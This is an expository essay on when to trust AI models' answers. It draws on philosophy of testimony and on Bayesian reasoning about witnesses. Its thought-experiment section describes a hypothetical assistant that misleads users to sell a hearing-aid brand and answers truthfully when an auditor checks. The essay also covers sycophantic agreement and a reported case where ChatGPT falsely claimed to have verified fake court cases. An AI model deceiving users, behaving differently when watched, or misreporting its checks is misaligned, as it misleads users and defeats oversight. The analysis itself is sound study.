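# Trusting what AI models say when their errors are not random

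## Four ways to be wrong one time in ten

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in court or in everyday conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what anyone knows about history, science, politics and other people comes from testimony. The philosophical problem is to explain when a listener may accept what someone else asserts. A source is the person, instrument or computer program that makes a statement, and a report is a single statement by a source that something is so.

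Language models are now among the sources that people consult most. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a primary tool for finding information, in competition with search engines, and as a source of personal and specialist advice. Scholars dispute whether these models have beliefs or intentions as a human witness does, but users still have to decide how far to believe their answers.

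A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it to do this on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust it in further stages, partly with ratings from people, so that it follows instructions and answers questions helpfully. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) worked out what this process implies for errors. Models seldom get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from other people's.

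Their proof relies on an easier task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Any model can do this, since it assigns a probability to every statement and the probable ones can be counted as valid. Where the model has no basis for telling them apart, it sorts badly, and Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model then generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

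Later training removes many of these errors. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy score was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer many questions and made far fewer errors. Users therefore have to expect some guesses, written as fluently as well-supported answers and more common on some questions than on others.

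### Reliability, calibration and calibrated trust

The reliability of a source is the probability that its report is true, and it is always relative to a class of questions and contexts. Writing *C* for the class,

r(C) = P(the report is true | the question and context belong to C).

Local reliability is reliability on the kind of question now at hand. An overall figure such as "90% reliable" is an average of local reliabilities, each weighted by the share of questions of that kind:

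r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Whoever chose the questions set the weights, so a different mix of questions can change the overall figure even when the source stays the same. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as the central difficulty in adopting such tools, because users care about local reliability but usually see only global signals of quality. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, goes further and thinks that a single percentage for a chatbot makes no sense, because the rate of true answers shifts with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. That seems too strong, since a percentage does make sense once all of those are specified, but advertised percentages rarely specify them.

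The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker had already argued in 1994 that testimony is too mixed a category to have one degree of trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of friends, who are probably very good at reporting what music they like but much worse on politics.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days to which she gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibrated trust means believing a report to the degree that reports of that kind, in that context, are true. A useful kind is narrow enough that the listener doesn't average over differences that matter, but broad enough to include other answers, so that there is a frequency to go by. The listener must also be able to recognise it before learning whether the answer is true.

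### The four assistants

Suppose four AI assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. They tie on a leaderboard and differ only in where their 100 errors fall.

The *random assistant* makes random errors, whose occurrence is unrelated to the subject, the context or any aim. The *drug-blind assistant* is wrong on all 100 questions about interactions between medicines and right on everything else. Its errors are systematic: they recur on a particular kind of question. The *agreeing assistant* is wrong in the 100 conversations in which the user begins by stating a mistaken view, which it then echoes. These errors are context-triggered, meaning that they depend on circumstances other than the question itself. The *self-serving assistant* is wrong in the 100 cases where misleading the user serves its aim, and its errors are strategic. (Whether a language model can have aims is a separate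 matter; the example only needs a source that behaves as if it had one.)

A listener should be 90% confident in each of the random assistant's answers. In any group of answers chosen in advance, whether by topic, time of day or the user's tone, about nine in ten will be true. Of 100 answers on drug interactions, for example, about 90 should be correct. The listener can't improve on the 90% estimate without checking the answer.

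An accuracy of 90% is far too high for the drug-blind assistant's answers about drug interactions, which are all false, and somewhat too low for its other answers, which are all true. The average also misleads anyone whose mix of questions differs from the original 1,000. The assistant is right half the time for a pharmacist who asks about interactions in half of their questions, and every time for a gardener who never asks about them.

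The user needs to know which subjects the model is unreliable on here, and where those subjects begin and end (for example, whether they include interactions between medicines and food). Spot checks on familiar subjects may not reveal this. Magnus describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science, and getting pretty good answers. It then gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related idea under a name that only a handful of papers use. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's success on one topic is little indication of how it will do on the next.

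The agreeing assistant's errors are harder for the user to spot, because it is wrong only when the view he has stated is wrong, and if he knew that he would not hold it. He can notice only that he has stated a view. Suppose users do so in 300 of the 1,000 conversations and are right in 200 of them. The assistant's answers in those 300 conversations are then true two times in three, exactly as often as the users were already right. Its agreement gives them no new evidence, though it may well feel like confirmation. In the other 700 conversations every answer is true, so a user who knows that stating a view changes the answer can avoid these errors by asking without stating one. Such an assistant is plausible, since *A practical risk framework for large language model use* traces a systematic tendency to agree with users to the stage of training that uses human feedback.

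A user of the self-serving assistant would need to know its aim and which answers advance it. Suppose the aim is to sell one brand of hearing aid. In 150 of the 1,000 conversations, someone asks which hearing aid to buy. The assistant recommends the brand every time, but it is the best choice for only 50 of those people. A recommendation of the brand is then right one time in three, and everything else the assistant reports is true. An accurate map of which subjects the assistant gets wrong would reveal this, but a strategic assistant can mislead the people drawing the map. If a bad recommendation to an auditor would lead the shop to withdraw the assistant, a truthful answer serves the aim better, and the auditor finds no errors. The user therefore also needs to know whether the assistant answers differently when someone is checking.

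A standard penalty makes the cost of using the average visible. Take the gap between the listener's degree of belief and the truth (1 for a true answer, 0 for a false one), square it, and average over all 1,000 answers. A listener who believes everything to degree 0.9 pays

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

with every one of the four assistants. The table shows what the same listener would pay after learning the pattern and using whatever he can notice before he knows the truth.

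| Assistant | What the listener can notice | Right degree of belief | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing that helps | 90% throughout | 0.09 |
| Drug-blind | The subject of the question | 0% on drug interactions, 100% elsewhere | 0 |
| Agreeing | Whether he has stated a view | 67% after a stated view, 100% otherwise | 0.067 |
| Self-serving | Whether the answer recommends the brand | 33% if it does, 100% otherwise | 0.033 |

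The listener who is 90% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated over the whole run in all four cases, because nine in ten of the answers are true. But he has calibrated trust only with the random assistant.

### Mixed patterns and hidden causes

A real model can be wrong in more than one of these four ways. It can err on a particular subject, defer to a user's mistaken opinion, and make scattered mistakes. Its error rate includes all of these errors.

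Some of the evidence for mixture comes from asking the same question many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually took at least 30 answers per question from models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They split the error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Both were present, in proportions that depended on the task, and variance made up a larger share on questions where a model reasoned at greater length. Averaging repeated answers reduces only variance. When they pooled up to 32 answers from o4-mini on a set of hard science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number pooled and bias did not change.

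Variance is different from random error as defined above. A model may give a different wrong answer every time but make errors only on drug interactions, so the subject still predicts the error. Or it may give the same wrong birthday for someone every time, while its birthday errors overall follow no pattern that a listener could use. Repeating a question tests whether the answer is stable, but the listener needs to know which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

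At least some AI errors follow patterns, even if they look random. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, whereas AI errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics. If so, every model would be roughly like the random assistant, and its average error rate would be a good enough guide. But the same essay mentions that models favour familiar place names even when the question is about more exotic locations. The birthdays and capitals discussed by Kalai and colleagues show another pattern.

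A more recent experiment shows how an average can hide such a pattern. Contracts often define an ordinary word in one clause and use it in others. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause obliges the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when given only the clause, and correctly when also given the definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, assembled 6,529 such questions from 303 commercial contracts. They had a much smaller model assign probabilities to the possible answers, then used the answer key to divide the questions into five groups by how much probability the correct answer received. GPT-5.6-terra answered 300 questions from each group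 without the definitions. It erred on 1.0% of questions in the group where the correct answer had received the most probability, and on 52.3% in the group where it had received the least. Weighted to represent the whole collection, its error rate was 13.2%, not far from one in ten.

Those errors would look random to a lawyer who sees only the clause and the answer. The answers read well and fit the passage, and nothing in the passage hints that a word has a special meaning. In a related test on invented vocabularies with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers did little to predict errors. But someone who has the whole contract can see the cause. Whether an error is random therefore often depends as much on what the listener knows as on the source. An error is random to a listener when nothing he can observe predicts it, and it may stop being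 random once he learns where to look.

The tests on invented vocabularies also show a single model making different kinds of error. GPT-6-astra erred on 36.5% of questions about common words to which Wu and Xiao had given a new meaning, 12.7% of those about made-up words and 4.2% of those about words in their usual sense. Its error rate thus depended strongly on the type of word, but it made some errors even when no word was redefined. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 such questions wrong at the first attempt. It repeated its wrong answer in all ten further attempts on 93 of them, and gave a different answer at least once on the other 136.

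Models drafted most of the questions and their answer keys. When one of the two researchers rechecked 27 questions, a sample weighted towards doubtful ones, 14 turned out to be invalid or poorly supported, though removing those barely changed how well the small model's scores ranked the errors. The questions also deliberately target definitions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user runs into the problem. The small model's ranking needs the answer key, which a user with a live question does not have. I think the evidence is still good enough for the narrower claim that a modest average can hide groups of questions whose error rates differ by a factor of fifty.

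### The listener's decisions

Someone who wants calibrated trust in a model first has to decide whether its word is a reason to believe anything. If it is, they have to work out how much a single report should change their mind. That depends on how reliable the model is, which they must often estimate without knowing the right answers.

An overall error rate is enough only if the errors are random. Otherwise, a user has to find the subjects on which the model errs, test whether certain contexts trigger errors, and ask whether the source might gain by misleading them. The model's stated confidence, its explanations and the reports of other models may also provide evidence, provided that the models do not all make the same mistakes. The user also has to ask how well people, themselves included, learn from experience when to trust a model. Only then can they decide whether to accept, check or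 reject a statement.

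## Deciding whether a model's word is a reason to believe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the central dispute about testimony with two cases like these. In the first, a sports reporter tells a friend that his team won last night's game. In the second, a stranger tells someone else the same thing. The reporter's friend is clearly justified in believing her because he knows that she is reliable. The stranger's listener doesn't know whether the stranger is reliable but has no reason for doubt, and philosophers disagree about whether he may believe what he heard. Someone who asks an unfamiliar language model a question is often in much the same position as the stranger's listener.

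### Reasons first, or trust first

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. On this view, testimony is not a separate source of justification, because it reduces to perception, memory and inference. The listener hears the statement, remembers that similar statements have turned out true, and infers that this one probably is too. David Hume gave the classic version in 1748, tracing all confidence in witnesses to experience of their truthfulness and of "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*).

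The main argument for reductionism is that the alternative makes people gullible. If readers needed no positive reasons to trust a source, they could justifiably believe whatever an unknown blogger wrote, as long as nothing about the post looked suspicious.

Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect this evidence without relying on testimony. A listener who checks Alice's statement with Bill has to check Bill's with Carly, and so on, so the checking either returns to Alice or never ends. Checking everything in person would avoid this problem, but nobody has time to confirm enough claims in history, medicine and biology that way.

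Elizabeth Fricker thinks testimony is too mixed for a single verdict and defends a local version, in which the listener needs reasons to think that this speaker is reliable about this sort of thing on this occasion. Someone whose friend announces a new puppy, for example, may remember visiting after earlier announcements and finding a puppy each time. No third person has to vouch for the friend, so this avoids the circularity Coady describes. But the requirement makes many ordinary beliefs look unjustified. Three-year-olds learn from parents whose record they can't have checked, and a traveller in a foreign city believes a passer-by's directions to the hotel. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. For the traveller, Kenyon argues that the setting can supply reasons even when the speaker is unknown (a local has little to gain by misdirecting a tourist, for example).

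Michaelian and Shieber further object, on psychological grounds, that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false, so few listeners could have the reasons that reductionists require. Sperber disputes this on empirical grounds, as do Harris and colleagues. If Michaelian and Shieber are right, the problem extends beyond reductionism, because whether people end up with true beliefs depends mostly on speakers being honest and competent, and hardly at all on listeners being vigilant.

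Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a report without positive reasons, provided he has no defeater, meaning evidence that removes or weakens his justification for believing it. Thomas Reid argued for this in 1764 from the behaviour of children. Trust in other people's words is strongest in small children, and experience restrains it. If the trust came from experience, it would grow as experience grew. Reid concluded that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them. He thought they are also disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when to withhold trust.

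Coady added that if a community's statements were mostly false, an outsider could never work out what its words meant. Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to say what is true. He calls the resulting right to believe the message an entitlement, which a listener can have without being aware of it.

One objection to a presumptive right to believe what we are told is that it makes listeners gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but he also has no idea whether the aliens are joking, or whether the marks are English at all. Green compares him to a person suddenly transported to an unfamiliar place, who sees objects through what looks like a window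 but could be a screen. If that person may trust his eyes without first ruling out the screen, it is unclear why the finder needs more before he believes the notebook. Goldberg and Henderson respond to the objection by adding a duty to the presumptive right, which is that the listener must stay alert for signs of unreliability. Fricker doubts that a presumption can survive such a duty, so the dispute is partly about which view should be called a presumptive right.

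### What the speaker has to contribute

Lackey's own view requires something of both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must in fact be reliable. One can object that a hearer may then do everything right and still lack justification because of a fault in the speaker that he had no way to detect. The reply is that justification should have something to do with truth, and listening carefully to an unreliable speaker doesn't lead to truth, even when the listener is blameless.

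Angus Ross, Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran defend the assurance view, on which a listener's reason to believe a speaker comes from the speaker vouching for what she says. These philosophers do not regard that assurance as evidence, unlike a footprint, which is evidence that someone walked past even though nobody vouches for it. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, point out that liars give assurances too, and use Paul Faulkner's theory of trust to reconnect assurance with truth. When a listener openly depends on a speaker, social norms give the speaker a reason to be honest, and she could lose her reputation if she is not. Trust can then make a true statement more likely, at least where the norms have some force.

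### The views applied to the four assistants

Suppose a user knows only that his assistant answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, so it could be any of the four assistants described earlier. Three of them each go wrong on a particular kind of answer, and he now receives that kind of answer from one of the three, such as an answer about drug interactions from the drug-blind assistant. The table shows whether each view lets him believe the answer. It applies global reductionism to the assistant's whole record and assumes that a machine cannot give assurances.

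| View | Random assistant | The other three, where their errors fall |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism | Yes | Yes |
| Local reductionism | Not yet | Not yet |
| Presumptive right | Yes | Yes |
| Lackey's hybrid | Yes | No |
| Assurance | No assurance to accept | No assurance to accept |

A global reductionist goes by average accuracy, which is the same for all four. A non-reductionist reaches the same verdict as long as the user hasn't heard about the pattern of errors. This doesn't refute non-reductionism, since a person can be justified in believing something false. But justification alone isn't enough for a user who wants calibrated trust.

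Local reductionists would withhold belief even from the assistant whose errors are random. A score of 900 out of 1,000 supports the next answer only if the user has grounds to think that the next question is like those in the test, and so far he has none. If he were as cautious as they are, he would miss out on many true answers.

Only Lackey's view separates the random assistant from the rest, because it makes the verdict depend partly on facts about the source. The user can't apply her view for the same reason, since he would first need to know which assistant he has. The verdict also depends on which class of questions we use to measure reliability, a difficulty epistemologists call the generality problem. Lackey's condition gives the right verdict on the drug-blind assistant only if it requires local reliability.

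For language models, the presumptive right and local reductionism have nearly the same practical consequences. Users already have general evidence that models guess at obscure facts and tend to agree with the people they talk to. When a user asks for a stranger's birthday, or for comments on his own theory, that evidence defeats the presumption in favor of believing the answer. To believe it anyway, he needs grounds for thinking that this particular answer is reliable, which local reductionists required from the start. The presumption holds only for questions where no known pattern of error applies.

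### Testimony, instrument reading or something between

Philosophers developed their theories of testimony for human speakers. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, although her definition seems broader because it allows a communication to count as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information.

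Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Peter Graham examined their case in a talk, "Did Claude Tell You That?", at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). If Cappelen and Dever are right, chatbots perform speech acts in the full sense, and theories of human testimony apply to them directly. Users would still have the same practical problem, because having a mind would not make the drug-blind assistant more accurate about medicines.

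On the other side, Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that machines cannot be insincere. A person can believe one thing and assert another without any fault in his mind, but Williams thought a machine whose output doesn't match its inner state has broken down. As Álvarez and Espinosa note, this argument assumes a machine designed to produce true statements. Language models don't fit that assumption well, because a system working as trained can still make a confident wrong guess, and the self-serving assistant would mislead people without malfunctioning.

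*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot bear responsibility. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting a claim means committing to defend it with reasons. Others can then hold the speaker to that commitment. On this view, a machine's outputs justify belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) likewise holds that a speaker can make assertions only if it is open to sanctions from those it deals with.

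The point about assertion may well be right, but the conclusion about belief seems too strong. A thermometer cannot take responsibility for its readings either, yet a reading of minus ten is still a reason to put on a coat. The reading is worth believing because someone calibrated the thermometer, whether or not anyone would accept blame for it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people take responsibility for thermometers, but *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) distinguishes accepting responsibility for an output from providing grounds for it. If a hospital took on liability for the drug-blind assistant, its patients could sue the hospital, but every answer about drug interactions would still be false. Liability could help more with the self-serving assistant, because a shop that pays for bad recommendations has a motive to change what the assistant is for.

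Ernest Sosa treats human testimony as a kind of instrument reading, and holds that both are useful because they regularly indicate the truth. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that people assert plenty of falsehoods, and that scientists have to make instruments reliable by comparing them with one another. For example, early thermometers that used different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used background theory to identify likely causes of the discrepancy, then adjusted the thermometers until they agreed as closely as possible.

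Like the thermometer in the lukewarm bath, a language model can be right wherever someone has checked it and wrong in between. But a thermometer's error changes gradually with temperature, for reasons physics explains, while a model's accuracy on one subject has no such orderly connection to its accuracy on the next. The account of rare and common facts by Kalai and colleagues is a start on a theory of model errors, though it covers only some kinds.

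Freiman and Miller prefer the term quasi-testimony for outputs that work like assertions but aren't quite the same thing. They list four differences from human speech: machines do not assert playfully, they keep to the contexts they were programmed for, they make different kinds of error, and they lack moral worth. The second difference no longer holds, since language models change subject freely. The point about errors is still more accurate. A small change in the input can cause a large error in the output, and automatic checks look for irregularities in the data but don't test whether the result makes sense. Freiman later proposed the concept of AI-testimony for output that states something, reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved, and resembles what a person would say. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and considers "quasi-testimony"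 unnecessary.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new concepts of this kind help much. In one example, a student generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union with language models, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor spots the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. Freiman's definition may exclude the essay because a human chose it. Even a perfect definition would not settle when to rely on such a text.

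Bell instead models the AI system as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He takes the method from the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. On her account, an inference from a model to its target works if the two share the features that produce the property of interest and no known difference interferes. To choose between two AI systems, for instance, a layperson can ask the same questions as about two human experts, such as how good their track records are and whether they have biases or interests. Bell leaves open whether the dispute over reductionism has the same answer for machines as for people.

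Bell counts track record among the features that are identical in people and machines. The record itself may be identical, but it supports different inferences. A doctor who is right about heart drugs probably knows about blood thinners too, because her training covered both. A chatbot's success on one subject carries over less well to related ones, as Magnus found. By Bell's own condition, that difference means a chatbot's good record on one subject doesn't justify trusting it on a related one. The difference doesn't rule out using its past answers on a subject to judge new answers of the same kind.

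At the UC Irvine conference, John Greco compared four accounts of how people come to know things from generative AI, which treat the system as an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extended agent or a group agent. He suggested that different accounts may suit different systems. Edward Mark proposed at the same conference that language models give indirect reports of what some authority would say. On his view, a user is justified in believing a claim if the authority did assert it, the model reliably reports it, and the user has good reason to believe that the model does so. This explains what is wrong with the drug-blind assistant, whose false answers misreport what pharmacologists say. The user still has to judge how reliable the model is on the subject.

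Calling a model an instrument can do harm, though. Faulkner argues that listeners should demand more of testimony than of perception, because people, unlike physical surroundings, can lie. Someone who relaxes because he thinks a model is only an instrument is less guarded against a self-serving assistant. An assistant can mislead him without having a mind, as long as its answers follow a pattern that serves an aim.

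### Whether Reid's reasons carry over

Reid's case for default trust depends on three dispositions working together. One is the listener's readiness to believe, which people bring to conversations with chatbots as they do to any other. The other two are harder to find there.

Models have something like a disposition to tell the truth on subjects that recur often in their training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes them as inheriting the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier. On that account, the inheritance supports belief only if the corrections that kept human reports accurate survive selection and training. They may survive for capital cities but not for birthdays. Reid's argument, however, requires a disposition to tell the truth that speakers carry from one subject to another. Humans also normally need a motive or a mistaken belief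 to say something false, whereas a model can do so by filling a gap with a guess.

People rely on cues to tell when to withhold trust, and Magnus explains why several of them fail. People who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject, but a model can learn the language without the physics. This also undermines Burge's argument as applied to chatbots, because training lets a model produce intelligible sentences even on subjects where it has no facts. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for the resulting condition, in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence.

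Implausible content still gives some errors away. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis got its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and nobody needs to know the thesis to see that two of the names are wrong. Plausible content is a poorer guide. A person usually marks the difference between a conjecture and a fact, and Magnus thinks that a chatbot's tone carries no such information. (Whether a model's stated confidence is really that uninformative is an empirical matter.)

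Magnus also argues that a chatbot could not be an authority, because it has a model of discourse but not of the world, and no concern for truth. He accepts that a system trained only on records of Othello games forms an internal representation of the board, but he considers any similar representation in a chatbot to be part of its model of discourse. Even if he is right about that, his conclusion is too strong, because a source can be highly reliable about capital cities without caring about them. His examples also come from ChatGPT in 2023, which could not consult a legal database. Many current assistants can search for sources and link to them, so a user can sometimes judge the source rather than the tone.

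### Credibility as a standard for advisers

*Credible LLMs* (Löschke, 2025) asks what would make a model deserve a place among human advisers. Philosophers often define trustworthiness as reliability plus something more, usually goodwill, and models have no goodwill. A common substitute is alignment with ethical values. Löschke finds this too broad for a system that advises on one field, and proposes credibility, which combines knowledge of the field with truthfulness. A credible model reliably gives correct information. It does not nudge users towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks.

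These conditions match the error patterns fairly well. A ban on nudging rules out the self-serving assistant, and a ban on telling people what they want to hear rules out the agreeing assistant. The drug-blind assistant would have to mark drug interactions as a gap in its knowledge. Random errors would remain. But Löschke's standard is meant for the model's designers, and a user can't tell from a single answer whether the model meets it.

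Löschke also thinks that people should add an AI expert's statement to their other evidence rather than let it replace their own judgement, because this keeps humans in control. This is sensible advice for the drug-blind assistant, since a patient who keeps his pharmacist's warning in mind has some protection. But it can mislead a user of the agreeing assistant, who counts his own opinion twice if he adds the assistant's agreement to his reasons.

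### Reasons on this occasion

Magnus ends with a rule, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. This is close to local reductionism, which suits language models better than it suits people. The objection about three-year-olds is much weaker here, because an adult who consults a chatbot can usually look elsewhere or leave the question open. Local reductionism also requires reasons that apply to the particular occasion, which is appropriate for a source whose reliability changes with the subject and the context.

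It is harder to establish good reason to believe a chatbot than a person. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions knows a good deal about people, and most of it applies to the passer-by. A friend builds up a record over years, but a chatbot's record may no longer apply, because developers can change it between conversations without telling anyone. When it stops giving a notorious wrong answer, Magnus points out, they may have improved it generally or just patched that one answer. Users can most easily check its answers on subjects they already know, where they least need help.

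Reductionists also want reasons that do not rest on testimony, which raises Coady's circle again. Hardly anyone can personally test a model on drug interactions, so a patient has to rely on published tests, which are testimony from researchers or from the company that sells the model. A strict reductionist would have to reject them. It seems more reasonable to accept other people's reports about the model as evidence, as long as those reports do not ultimately come from the model itself or from someone who gains from a good result. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers over nonexistent court cases that ChatGPT had supplied. One of them had checked the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and got the reply that it had double-checked them in legal databases.

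A good reason to believe a model's answer depends on the kind of error the model makes. For the drug-blind assistant, a user would need to compare its answers on drug interactions with a pharmacist's reference work. For the agreeing assistant, the user only needs to have asked without stating a view. For the self-serving assistant, the user needs evidence from hearing-aid recommendations it made when nothing suggested an audit. A user who has no such reason can still treat the answer as a lead and look up the book or drug it mentions.

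*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) is about what AI systems report about their own inner states, but its argument applies more widely. People who form beliefs and act on a model's outputs already treat it as a source with some credibility, so they need a principled reason to dismiss everything it says in another domain. A known pattern of errors is such a reason. If an assistant is known to be unreliable about drugs, a gardener can consistently believe what it says about roses and ignore what it says about her blood-pressure tablets.

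## Calculating what one report is worth

A user who has some reason to believe a model's answer still has to decide how much it should change their mind. By the eighteenth century, mathematicians were asking the same question about human witnesses. They answered it with what is now called Bayes' rule, often using the example of a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten.

### Bayes' rule for a single report

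Let H be a claim and E the event that a source reports H. Before the report, the listener gives the claim a probability P(H), called the prior. The probability that H is true and the source reports it is P(H) × P(E | H), where P(E | H) means the probability of the report if the claim is true. The probability that H is false and the source reports it anyway is P(not-H) × P(E | not-H). Once the report has arrived, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds on H are the ratio between them:

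P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. It measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an example from McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, a hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and the evidence is ten times more probable if it is true. The odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53%. (McGrew rounds this to 0.5.)

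A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 gives the listener no reason to change his confidence in the claim. The agreeing assistant echoes a user's view whether it is right or wrong, so its agreement has a ratio of 1. The self-serving assistant's recommendation of its brand of hearing aid also has a ratio of 1, because it recommends that brand whether or not it is the best. A report with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim. If the drug-blind assistant gets every yes-or-no question about drug interactions wrong, its "yes" has a ratio of 0 and the user can be sure that the answer is no. The 90% accuracy that the assistants share is not enough to work out any of these ratios.

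### Laplace's urn

Classical treatments usually give each witness a fixed average truthfulness and assume that different witnesses err independently. The logician John Venn criticised both assumptions in *The Logic of Chance* (third edition, 1888). The independence assumption matters only when several witnesses agree, but the fixed average is a problem even with a single witness.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Laplace imagined an urn that holds the numbers 1 to 1,000. Someone draws one number, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that it is 79.

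Counting is the easiest way to see the answer. In 10,000 draws, 79 comes out about 10 times, and the witness correctly announces it 9 times. Some other number comes out 9,990 times, and he lies about 999 of those draws. If each lie is equally likely to name any of the 999 numbers that did not come out, only one lie names 79. Nine out of ten announcements of 79 are true, so the listener should be 90% confident, even though 79 had only one chance in a thousand beforehand.

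Now suppose that the witness names 79 whenever he lies about another number. All 999 of those lies now name 79, against the same 9 true announcements. The probability that 79 came out is

0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999) = 9/1,008,

or about 0.9%. The witness still lies one time in ten. When he announces any number other than 79 he is almost always right (8,991 times out of 8,992), so the listener has an excellent witness for every number but one.

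Laplace considered a milder case, in which the witness has staked money on 79 and thinks people will give him more credit if they believe it came out. Laplace supposed that such a witness names 79 in one lie out of nine, which lowers the probability that 79 came out to 9/120, or 7.5%. The stake also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth when 79 does come out, but even if he always did, the probability would be only 10/121, or 8.3%.

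If *s* is the chance that a lie about another number names 79, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / (0.1 × *s*). The table shows how much this ratio depends on *s* when truthfulness stays at nine in ten.

| Chance that a lie names 79 | Likelihood ratio | Probability that 79 came out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 999 | 8,991 | 90% |
| 1 in 9 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Certain | 9 | 0.9% |

Laplace used the same reasoning against an argument of Pascal's. If witnesses promise an infinity of happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain rule, obeying seems worthwhile however weak their testimony is, because even a tiny chance of an infinite good is worth having. Laplace replied that lying witnesses have the greatest interest in promising as much as possible, like a witness with a stake in the highest number in the urn. The larger the promise, the less probable their testimony makes it, so the infinity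 drops out of the calculation.

### Deceiving and being mistaken

So far the witness can lie but always knows which number came out. In the more technical chapter *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), Laplace also allowed for mistakes. He wrote *p* for the probability that the witness does not try to deceive and *r* for the probability that the witness is not mistaken, which gives four hypotheses.

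| | Not mistaken | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Does not deceive | Announces the right number | Announces a wrong number that he believes is right |
| Deceives | Announces a number that he knows is wrong | Announces a number that he believes is wrong, which may happen to be right |

If the urn holds *n* numbers and errors of both kinds fall evenly on them, the probability that the announced number came out is

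pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (n − 1).

The second term covers the case where a liar is mistaken and names the right number by accident. With 1,000 numbers, this hardly ever happens. If *p* and *r* are both 0.95, the result is 0.9025, almost exactly *pr*. With only two numbers, a mistaken liar always names the right one, and the result rises to 0.905.

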